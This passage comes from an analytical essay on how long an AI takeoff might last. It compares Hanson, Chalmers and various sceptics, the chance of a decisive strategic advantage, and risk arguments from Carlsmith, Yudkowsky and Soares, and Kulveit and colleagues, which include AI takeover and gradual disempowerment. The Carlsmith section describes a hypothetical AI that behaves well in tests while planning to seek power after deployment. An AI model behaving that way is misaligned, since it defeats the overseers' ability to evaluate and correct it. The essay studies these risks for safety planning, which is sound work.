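In *When Is “Soon”?*, Hanson objected instead that Chalmers's worries about AI make sense only if the takeoff is sudden. Hanson had earlier debated Yudkowsky on their shared blog. They agreed that "machine intelligence is coming and will matter lots", but Yudkowsky favoured what they called "foom". In a typical foom scenario, one apparently harmless machine in a basement grows so powerful over a weekend that it takes over the world, and its values change radically in the process.

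Hanson proposed treating conflict between people and machines like conflict between generations. Older people already use contracts and other social arrangements to pay younger people for some loyalty. Chalmers objected that the difference in power would be enormous, so people might have too little to offer an AI+, and an AI+ might have little reason to respect human law.

Hanson answered that a difference that large makes sense in a foom but not if civilisation merely speeds up. He imagined the next 300 years bringing as much change as the last 100,000. People at opposite ends of those 100,000 years differed enormously in power, but each generation dealt only with neighbours of roughly comparable power. If neighbouring generations remain comparable in power, he argued, our descendants can manage their conflicts as our ancestors did, with the same events happening closer together.

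Hanson foresaw the reply that many more generations would be alive at once. To answer it, he imagined a world without an industrial revolution, where the economy took a thousand years to double but people could preserve brains in plastic. Over the next thousand generations, later generations would revive a few people from each earlier one. He didn't think this would suddenly make conflict between generations unmanageable, or make it crucial that no future generation ever had the wrong values.

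The argument depends on people staying close to the machines they deal with. Suppose again that AI++ requires a hundredfold gain, made at a steady rate. In a 300-year takeoff, the newest machines become about 1.8 times as capable during a forty-year career. Hanson describes roughly this situation, and his argument seems reasonable there. In an eighty-year takeoff, the machines become ten times as capable over the same career.

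At a 10% gain per generation, the eighty-year takeoff has 49 generations of machines, each lasting about twenty months. Each machine is then comparable to its predecessor, as Hanson requires, and the machines might well manage their conflicts with one another. But a person who was thirty when the takeoff began would be about 24 generations behind by seventy. Hanson imagines descendants whose lives speed up along with civilisation, but ordinary people's lives won't, unless they become emulations or find some other way to keep up.

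In the plastic-brain example, ordinary people would therefore be like the revived brains rather than the generation that revives them. Hanson is probably right that a few revived ancestors wouldn't endanger anyone. But they would depend on the goodwill of far more powerful people who had little need of them, which was Chalmers's original worry.

A defender of Hanson could say that the machines will protect old property rights out of self-interest. Each generation of machines will soon be outdated too, and if it takes what people own, its successors may treat it the same way. This gives people some protection, but Chalmers had already mentioned a discouraging precedent, the way invading societies treated indigenous ones. Invaders often respected one another's property while taking indigenous people's land.

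Hanson predicted that the world economy would come to double every one to twelve months, and his argument is weakest in that future. Even at one doubling a year, the economy would grow about a thousandfold in a decade, and people who lived at the old speed would quickly fall behind. Hanson is therefore better described as sceptical of a sudden takeoff by one machine than of fast growth.

Even if AI++ comes within centuries, it doesn't follow that there will be large differences in power between people and the machines they live with. To show that there will be, Chalmers also has to assume that many generations of machines will pass within one human lifetime. This is a much weaker assumption than a rapid takeoff, because the process can be gradual, last for decades and involve thousands of competing machines.

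### Soon compared with what?

Hanson drew the more general lesson that it often isn't enough to say something will happen "soon", and that it is better to say what other relevant timescale this is short compared with. A patient told that they will die of cancer soon would care whether that means before researchers find a cure, or before their children grow up. Hanson wrote that he might not mind a cancer that progressed ten times faster than expected if everything else went a hundred times faster.

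On this rule, whether Chalmers's "soon after" is true depends on the comparison. A few decades are very short compared with the 100,000 years that culture took, which is all Chalmers needed for his reply about IQ and culture. They are also about the length of a career, short enough for people to fall far behind the machines. But they are long compared with the time companies now take to develop a new model.

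Ord describes one danger of self-improving AI: it would probably speed up AI capabilities relative to safety research, deliberation inside AI companies, and society's ability to understand and respond. A ten-year takeoff could then be too fast if those processes stayed at their present pace, while a three-year one could be manageable if they sped up more than capabilities did.

But absolute speed also matters, because some processes can hardly speed up. Children will presumably still need about eighteen years to grow up, and elections will still take place every few years. For these, a three-year takeoff differs from a thirty-year one, however quickly everything else changes.

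### What different sceptics deny

Chalmers counted about seven of the 26 symposium articles as wholeheartedly sceptical of a singularity, and three more, including Hanson's, as mildly sceptical. By his account, only three of the seven discussed his arguments in detail. The label "sceptic" covers very different positions, both in the symposium and since. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord argued there that ordinary computers can never lead to AI++, while the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have more recently argued that AI is a "normal technology". Their positions and the others compare like this:

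| Sceptic | Main target | AI+ | Eventual AI++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bringsjord | The possibility of AI++ | Denied | Denied |
| McDermott | The possibility of AI++ | Allowed | Doubted |
| Thorstad | Sustained, accelerating growth | Left open | Left open |
| Walsh | The inevitability of an explosion | Left open | Left open |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Rapid, disruptive effects on society | Left open | Left open |
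| Hanson | A sudden takeoff by one machine | Accepted | Accepted |

"Left open" means only that the person's objection is compatible with the claim. Some people in those rows may not agree that superintelligence will come eventually.

**Doubts about whether AI++ is possible.** Some imaginable machines could solve problems that no ordinary computer can, however much time it has. Bringsjord's main argument, as Chalmers reports it, is that an ordinary computer can't create one of these more powerful machines, so AI++ is out of reach. Bringsjord also argued that people already belong to the more powerful class, so AI can't even reach the human level.

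Chalmers answered that computational class is a poor measure of intelligence. If the human brain is an ordinary computer, then mice, apes and Einstein all belong to the same class, which may also include systems much more intelligent than Einstein. If people belong to a higher class, then nature must contain processes beyond ordinary computing, and engineers might be able to use those too. This seems a good answer to both arguments.

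According to Chalmers, McDermott thought it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can support a civilisation were also the highest level possible. That is a reason to expect AI+. But McDermott saw little reason to think that AI++ was possible, so he did not accept even the claim that superintelligence will come eventually.

Another of the seven, the AI researcher Igor Aleksander, mainly objected that human-level AI was far away, and that building anything more intelligent would require complete self-knowledge and a complete psychology. Chalmers replied that the first point cast doubt on human-level AI within years or perhaps decades, but not within centuries. He added that emulation could come before theoretical understanding, and that machine learning might take a route unlike human intelligence. Aleksander's confidence that human-level AI was far away looks much less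 justified now than it did in 2012, but it was never an objection to a rapid takeoff after human-level AI arrived.

Thorstad raises five objections to the claim that machine intelligence will keep growing at an accelerating rate until it exceeds human intelligence by orders of magnitude. He criticises Bostrom's model, among others. In that model, intelligence first doubles after 7.5 months and reaches a thousand times its starting level just before month 18, when the curve goes to infinity.

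He grants "for the sake of argument" that general intelligence is a coherent idea, and that AI "may meaningfully approach human intelligence". This concedes less than it seems to, because people often grant premises they don't believe when they think the argument fails anyway, and because a machine that only approaches human intelligence needn't reach even the first of Chalmers's levels.

Thorstad says that sceptics do not deny that proportionality held at some points in the history of AI. He also accepts that diminishing returns may not seriously threaten research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". A jump of that size could conceivably produce AI+, though he doesn't say so. He allows that an explosion is physically possible, and he says that some weaker claims about economic growth are highly contentious but deserve serious consideration.

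None of this commits him to eventual AI++, but his examples of slow growth show that he would have to change little to accept it. At the 2% annual growth in his example, intelligence would increase a hundredfold in about 233 years. If that were enough for AI++, superintelligence would still arrive within centuries. A person could consistently accept that forecast and call the singularity hypothesis false.

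If gains in intelligence shrink fast enough, they never add up to AI++, so doubts about proportionality apply to whether AI++ arrives at all as well as to how quickly. A sceptic who thinks research will keep getting harder therefore has to say how much harder to make clear whether they expect a slow takeoff or none.

A comparison that Chalmers heard from a teacher at a talk in Berkeley helps explain this scepticism. Suppose we train a "superteacher" who is better than any existing teacher at every kind of teaching, including training teachers. The superteacher could then train someone better still, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. Hardly anyone expects one, although most people think that good teachers can train other good teachers. Chalmers suggested that proportionality may fail for teaching, because a teacher who is 10% better needn't have pupils who teach 10% better, and the brain's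 limits may cause diminishing returns. He thought one could argue that designing AI is different. Machines needn't share the brain's limits, so the comparison is fairly weak evidence against an explosion, but it shows that someone can accept small improvements without accepting an endless series of them.

According to *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Walsh argued that an intelligence explosion is "far from inevitable", which leaves open whether it is likely. One of his arguments was that advocates treat human intelligence as a special threshold after which machines can quickly improve themselves, without explaining why. This is a good objection to a sudden change at exactly the human level, but a weaker one to a gradual acceleration that begins earlier, which METR's measurements at Anthropic suggest is possible. In his example of gains that halve each time, a machine can still become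 almost twice as intelligent as it was at the start, which could be enough for AI+.

*What Improves, Who Drives It* (2026), a recent paper on self-improving AI, takes no firm side. It treats recursive improvement as a serious research goal but warns that demonstrated gains over a few generations don't necessarily imply sustained acceleration. One obstacle it mentions is that validation takes more and more resources. A company has to check that a new system really is better, and this may take longer as systems become harder for people to evaluate. Each generation could then be much better than the last without taking any less time to produce.

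**Doubts about the effect on society.** *From AGI to ASI* reports Narayanan and Kapoor's 2025 view that AGI might have profound effects, but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and slowly enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions. This is mainly a claim about what happens outside the laboratory. It is compatible with a company going from AI to AI+ in two years, if hospitals, courts and factories take much longer to change.

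The view that AI will remain a normal technology is harder to combine with AI++. A machine as far beyond us as we are beyond a mouse could have effects no larger than a smartphone's only if people hardly used it, or if something stopped it from turning its intelligence into power. Someone who holds this view may therefore expect AI++ to be very distant or impossible. But being sceptical about AI's effects doesn't commit anyone to a date for AI++, or to the claim that it will ever exist.

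Even without a takeoff, AI could change a great deal by getting cheaper. *From AGI to ASI* estimates that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload will fall at least fourfold a year if present trends in hardware and software efficiency continue. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. The paper calls the result "cognitive industrialisation", and it doesn't require the best models to gain new abilities.

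McDermott and Thorstad could accept this forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor could too, if they expected institutions to adopt the cheaper systems slowly. The effect might also be smaller than one would expect from the prices, because work that only people can do would become a bottleneck, and much of the most useful work may need newer, more expensive models.

### A weak singularity can still be fast

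Some defenders of the singularity hypothesis have responded to critics by defending a weaker claim. In *Rebooting the singularity*, the philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Forethought's Tom Davidson distinguish weak and strong versions of the hypothesis. They argue that the weak version has much better arguments for it, faces weaker objections, and is "nearly as worrisome" for AI safety. They also defend the strong version, using a growth model and evidence from machine learning.

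The abstract of their paper defines the singularity hypothesis as the claim that "a period of rapid technological progress" will follow once AI can contribute to AI research. It doesn't define the two versions separately, but if both are versions of this hypothesis, even the weak one is a claim about speed.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, the abstract of a talk, describes the most extreme takeoffs as "highly improbable", but treats it as credible that self-improvement could change AI's capabilities in ways that matter for safety "in a short span of time".

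*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) uses the labels "weak" and "strong" differently. In its terms, a weak singularity happens when machine intelligence exceeds human intelligence, and a strong one when machine intelligence approaches infinity in a finite time. The weak version has no time limit, so someone who expects machines to overtake people in 2500 accepts it. That person has not conceded that progress will be rapid, and so hasn't accepted what Kirk-Giannini and Davidson defend.

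How much a sceptic concedes by accepting the weak version depends on what counts as rapid. If it is enough for the pace of progress to roughly double, as METR found at Anthropic, a sceptic could accept the weak version for one company today and still expect the takeoff to last most of a century. If rapid means ten years of progress in one year, there is no evidence yet that this has happened anywhere.

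If the danger comes from people having too little time to react, a short burst of progress would plausibly be nearly as worrying as a full explosion. Ord points out that larger jumps between models would give society less chance to learn from the harm that moderately powerful systems do. A few fast generations could have this effect without coming close to AI++.

But some of the worst outcomes don't automatically follow from a burst of progress that ends with AI slightly better than the best human researchers. Thorstad describes advocates of the strong hypothesis as expecting machines orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, powerful enough to make humanity extinct or irrelevant at will. Such a burst wouldn't produce those machines. Showing that many slightly superhuman systems could do comparable damage would take a separate argument from the one about AI++. There may well be a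 good one, since these systems could run in millions of copies and think much faster than people.

According to the episode notes for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, an interview recorded in October 2025, people "keep backpedaling to weaker versions when challenged". This criticism is fair when someone defends a weak version and then goes back to assuming the consequences of the strong one, but less fair when they say clearly which claim they have given up.

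The objection also doesn't fit Chalmers very well, because he had chosen a moderate claim before these critics objected to the stronger one. His original paper (Chalmers 2010) separated three senses of "singularity". The loose sense is ever faster technological change with unpredictable consequences, and the strict sense requires speed and intelligence to become infinite. He thought the core sense was Good's recursive process, with or without a speed explosion or infinite growth.

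Chalmers's slow reading also differs from the weak hypothesis. If AI++ arrives after eighty years of steady progress, his conclusion is true even though progress was never unusually rapid. The weak hypothesis seems to be true if AI research makes ten years of progress in one and then stops permanently just above the level of the best humans, but in that case AI++ never arrives. A sceptic of rapid takeoff can therefore accept Chalmers's conclusion more easily than the weak hypothesis, despite its name.

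## What the length of takeoff changes for safety strategy

Someone who expects AI++ two years after human-level AI should prepare differently from someone who expects it thirty years after, even if both think machines may eventually endanger humanity. They disagree about how much people could learn during the takeoff and which precautions have to exist before it starts.

### When a lead becomes decisive

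Bostrom thought that in a fast or moderate takeoff, a single project would probably gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other resources large enough to dominate the world. That project could then form a "singleton", a world order with one decision-making agency at the top.

This reasoning depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the leading project's head start over the next one. Suppose AI++ requires a hundredfold gain in capability, made at a steady exponential rate, and the leader is six months ahead. If the takeoff lasts six weeks, the leader finishes before its rival starts and is then a hundred times as capable. If it lasts two years, the leader is about 3.2 times as capable as its rival for most of that time. If it lasts thirty years, the leader is only about 8% more capable for most of that time.

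If growth accelerates, the same lead in time produces a larger gap in capability. In Bostrom's 18-month model, when the leader reached a thousand times its starting intelligence, a rival ten months behind would have only about doubled its own.

But a more capable project isn't necessarily able to dominate everyone else. In *Superintelligence 7*, KatjaGrace (2014) asked an online reading group how large a jump would be enough. One estimate was that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete the rest of the world. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that even this would give the team only a modest share of world output, and that a thousandfold increase would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change would give a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world.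 Without rapid change, he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

Another member cited the Spanish conquests of the Aztec and Inca empires, in which a few hundred men with better technology defeated millions. Others replied that disease and many local allies also helped the Spanish. Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, later added that an AI could find human allies too.

Kokotajlo (2019) argued that a decisive lead is possible even in a "soft" takeoff, which he described as the Industrial Revolution at ten to a hundred times the speed. If the Industrial Revolution took about eighty years, the AI version would last between ten months and eight years, and a one-year lead would be worth ten to a hundred years of industrial progress. He gave a single project at least a 30% chance of pulling ahead in such a world. The opposing view is that rivals would buy or steal the technology and that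 coalitions would form against the front-runner. Theft and copying might also get faster, which would make a one-year lead harder to keep. In his *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo wrote that one of his key arguments had been "importantly flawed", though he offered an improved version.

Some national strategies assume that a country could gain a decisive advantage. In Situational Awareness' *The free world must prevail*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that superintelligence will give its owner a decisive military advantage and that "every month of lead will matter for safety too", because a tight race is the most dangerous situation. At the steady rates above, a month's lead is worth about 21% in a two-year takeoff and 1.3% in a thirty-year one. In the slower case, gaining a month would not justify neglecting safety.

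### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad welcomes attempts to argue for existential risk without assuming a singularity, but thinks they face three hurdles that Bostrom's argument avoids.

1. Slower progress gives rival projects more time to compete and gives people more time to notice and react, so it is harder to show that any AI could take control of the world.
2. Less powerful systems might not be able to cause an existential catastrophe. Thorstad notes that even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon would probably fall far short of one.
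3. If the danger is distant, working on it now may be less useful. Research on today's systems may not apply to later ones, just as safety methods for logic-based expert systems might not apply to deep learning. Future generations may also be richer and better informed, with fewer urgent problems such as extreme poverty.

Only the time to react depends directly on how long the takeoff lasts. The machines' power depends on the level they reach, and the case for waiting depends on when the danger arrives. Thorstad can treat all three together because the hypothesis he rejects combines great speed with enormous intelligence. But someone who expects a thirty-year takeoff to end in AI++ still expects extremely powerful machines, so the objection about weaker systems applies only to the years before AI++.

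Each of the hurdles has good replies. More time helps only if people use it, and rival projects don't protect anyone if all of them build dangerous systems. The nuclear comparison is limited because a bomb can't adapt to what the survivors do, whereas an AI could copy itself and keep looking for weaknesses. People could also lose control permanently even if most of them survived. Waiting for a richer generation makes sense only if that generation will still be able to act.

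None of these replies shows that a catastrophe is likely, and Thorstad is right that its defenders need a detailed argument.

### Risk arguments that don't need speed

Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues from a series of premises about AI systems that pursue goals, rather than from a singularity. According to *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), his argument requires systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, military strategy, engineering or persuasion. Further premises are that some of these systems would be misaligned and would seek power to achieve their goals, and that together they would eventually disempower humanity permanently, which would be an existential catastrophe.

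Carlsmith's argument needs something like AI+ in a few important areas, but not AI++. It sets no maximum length for the takeoff, though it does have a deadline, since Carlsmith is concerned with what happens by 2070. Thorstad objects that Carlsmith never argues at length that abilities such as hacking, raising money and social influence would be enough to disempower everyone. The argument would still have this gap if the takeoff were very fast but stopped at that level.

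Carlsmith's argument relies on people failing to correct the problem rather than on speed. He would prefer "warning shots", incidents in which people notice weaker systems seeking power, to come early, because a short interval between the warnings and highly capable systems leaves less time for research and decisions. But he doubts that a slow escalation guarantees an adequate response, since people may pay attention to a hard problem and still not solve it. The most worrying warnings, in which an AI behaves well during tests while planning to seek power after deployment, may also come late, because an AI must be fairly sophisticated to understand the difference between the two.

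The title of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a conditional claim about superintelligence. Ethics Unwrapped's *AI ethics if someone builds it will we all die* quotes the thesis more fully, with the qualification that the builder uses "anything remotely like current techniques". The thesis has no time limit, so its truth doesn't depend on whether superintelligence takes a week or forty years to build. It relies on the claim that nobody knows how to align such a machine with human interests, and doesn't require an intelligence explosion.

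The length of the takeoff still matters because of this qualification. After thirty years, the techniques for building AI might be quite unlike today's, in which case the thesis wouldn't apply. Yudkowsky has been pessimistic about how people would use extra time. In a 2022 post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, he predicted that humanity wouldn't solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus, 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

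*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose power without superintelligence or a conspiracy of machines. Economies and governments, it argues, serve people reasonably well largely because they depend on them. Wages have made up about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumers account for around 70% of spending. If AI does the work, most of the money will no longer go to workers, and companies will have less reason to produce what people want. Governments could become like oil states, which can ignore their citizens because they don't rely on taxing them. An AI police force would also be less likely than a human one to refuse an order.

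In this argument, the danger comes from competition rather than speed. Companies and countries that keep people in charge lose to those that don't, even if every AI does exactly what its owner asks. The obvious remedies can also backfire. For example, if the state gives everyone an income from AI profits, people no longer depend on employers, but they depend much more on the state.

Gradual disempowerment happens as machines replace people throughout society, and a takeoff of a few weeks would leave little time for that. A longer takeoff reduces the risk that one project seizes control, but gives institutions more time to stop depending on people. Gradual disempowerment could still happen quickly. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Andrew Critch, who estimated a 40% chance that people will cede control between 2030 and 2040 in a way that leads to extinction.

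Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this scenario includes feedback that worsens disempowerment but none that limits it. People who expect to lose their jobs or influence may organise, vote or fight, possibly long before advanced AI arrives. He compares this to a bank run, in which customers who wrongly expect a bank to fail cause it to fail. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, describes anger at data centres as a sign of growing distrust of AI. This anger suggests that such resistance has begun.

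The objection is only partly fair. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that growing economic power would help companies influence politics and public opinion. Resistance could still make the outcome much less certain than they suggest. It takes time to organise, so it is more likely to matter in a thirty-year takeoff than in a two-year one.

| Argument | What replaces speed | Effect of a longer takeoff |
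|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith | People fail to correct AI systems that seek power | More warnings, if people act on them |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Nobody knows how to align superintelligence | More time for better techniques |
| Kulveit and colleagues | Competition pushes people out of the economy and the state | More time to resist, but also more time for the loss of influence |

### How long responses take

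Hanson's rule is that "soon" has to mean soon compared with something. For safety strategy, the relevant comparison is with the time people need to respond. The United States provided several examples in 2026.

On June 2, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary review of the most advanced models. Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. According to Mondaq's *New executive order sets voluntary framework for AI oversight and cybersecurity*, this replaced an earlier plan for a 90-day review.

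The review is "voluntary", and the order rules out using it as the basis for mandatory licensing. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to remove two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, from public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, and the government approved a broad release on July 8. The Center for American Progress calls this a licensing system in all but name. The administration finalised the framework in early August, about four months after Anthropic announced Mythos's hacking abilities. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the framework was still unpublished. It remained so in mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that even the range of models it covers was unclear.

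Other responses take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force in August 2024. The UN General Assembly called for a treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons in December 1961, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in March 1970.

Suppose again that a takeoff consists of 49 generations, now of equal length. The last three columns of this table give the number of generations that would pass during each response:

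| Response | Duration | Six-week takeoff | Two-year takeoff | Thirty-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review under the White House order | Up to 30 days | 35 | 2 | 0.1 |
| METR's study at Anthropic | 11 weeks | All 49 | 5 | 0.3 |
| US framework, from the Mythos announcement to the final version | About 4 months | All 49 | 8 | 0.5 |
| EU AI Act, from proposal to entry into force | 3 years 3 months | All 49 | All 49 | 5 |
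| Non-Proliferation Treaty, from UN resolution to entry into force | 8 years 3 months | All 49 | All 49 | 13 |

Governments sometimes move much faster than this. The Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models ten days after the executive order, and the US Patriot Act became law within seven weeks of the attacks of September 11, 2001. But the department already had export controls it could use, and Congress acted after a disaster that nobody could overlook, whereas a takeoff inside a company might be much harder to see.

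The 30-day review has a more basic weakness as a response to takeoff, because the access period depends on a planned release and a company can use a model for its own AI research without releasing it. Developers can consult the government about models still under development, but the order doesn't require them to. The benchmarks also measure hacking ability rather than the ability to build better AI. Several generations of models could therefore each help build the next before any of them had a 30-day review.

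### What works at each length

In a six-week takeoff, a new generation would appear about every 21 hours. People couldn't study one model's failures before building the next, so almost every safeguard would have to be in place before the takeoff began. A pause would be extremely valuable, since even six weeks would double the time available, but somebody would need the authority and the information to order it within days. Rules could help by setting in advance what triggers a pause. Anthropic's threshold for faster AI research shows that a company can define such a trigger, but it may be hard to tell when progress has passed it.

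A two-year takeoff allows some trial and error. Generations would last about two weeks, so by the time a study like METR's ended, the system it described would be five generations old. Researchers could still learn from failures that many generations shared. A six-month pause would extend the takeoff by a quarter and allow time for two such studies. A six-week training delay like Anthropic's recent one would extend the takeoff by about 6% if it held back every project. A law that took as long as the AI Act would arrive too late unless legislators had started on it well before the takeoff.

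If takeoff lasts thirty years, ordinary regulation has a reasonable chance. Each generation would last about seven months, and legislatures could revise their laws several times. A six-week pause would add almost nothing to the total time. Detailed rules written at the start would probably become outdated. The European Commission proposed the AI Act nineteen months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators later had to add rules for general-purpose models.

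Even over thirty years, trial and error works only for failures that people can detect and survive. If Carlsmith is right that the most dangerous kinds of deception require sophisticated systems, we might learn little about such deception from decades of experience with weaker systems. A long takeoff would still give researchers more time to study the first systems capable of it, as long as developers didn't immediately replace those systems.

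### An early arrival or a short takeoff?

People often call AI safety urgent without saying whether they expect human-level AI soon or a short takeoff. These beliefs support different priorities. Suppose human-level AI arrives in either 2028 or 2080, and the takeoff lasts either two years or thirty.

If human-level AI arrives in 2028 and AI++ follows in 2030, there would be no time to wait for new treaties or a new theory of alignment. The most useful work would improve the monitoring, security and control of systems like today's. Governments would have to rely mostly on powers they already have or laws they could pass quickly, and an early pause would help more than a late one.

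If AI arrives in 2028 but AI++ only in 2058, people would need to deal with human-level systems almost immediately but would have decades to prepare for superintelligence. Disempowerment through competition would deserve much more attention. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenue to support human participation, and developing AI delegates that represent people's interests. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, and say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping disempowerment. Thorstad thinks windfall clauses, which would bind companies to share very large profits from AI, would deserve a herculean effort if the singularity hypothesis were true but would be less urgent if progress were slower.

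If AI arrives in 2080 and AI++ follows in 2082, Thorstad's doubts about present technical research are strong, because the systems of 2080 may have little in common with ours. But a two-year takeoff is too short to build institutions that need ten years. It would make sense to invest in general theory, international agreements and ways of verifying them, and then keep them up to date for decades so that they are ready when the takeoff begins in 2080.

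If AI arrives in 2080 and AI++ in 2110, the case for urgent action is weakest. A research community of about a hundred people, the size Chalmers wanted, could study the basic questions and watch for signs that either might arrive sooner. Most detailed regulation could wait until people knew what the machines were like.

It is more sensible now to plan for an early arrival than a late one. Recent forecasts have often underestimated AI, and some researchers argue that human-level AI already exists. Expectations about the length of the takeoff vary much more. The median researcher in the 2023 survey gave a two-year takeoff only a 10% chance, while Lifland, who measures from an earlier starting point, gives a takeoff of less than three years a 60% chance.

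Even the lower figure can justify preparing for a short takeoff. Suppose drafting an emergency law now costs 1 unit, and having it ready is worth 50 units in a short takeoff and nothing in a long one, because legislators would then have time to write a better law. With a 10% chance of a short takeoff, the expected benefit is 5 units, or five times the cost. Waiting for clearer evidence would also use up preparation time. If it takes a year of measurements to recognise that progress keeps accelerating, half of a two-year takeoff will be over by then.

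This calculation supports preparations that are cheap and easy to reverse. The case for racing for a decisive lead is much weaker, because racing could bring the danger closer and would gain little in a long takeoff. The case for permanent emergency powers is also weak. The Center for American Progress warns that a president with sole control over releases could favour political allies or companies in which his family had invested. It wants Congress to consider a clear but temporary power to restrict a model, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override. Congress could set those limits now, without knowing how long the takeoff will last, and an official could then restrict a dangerous model within days.
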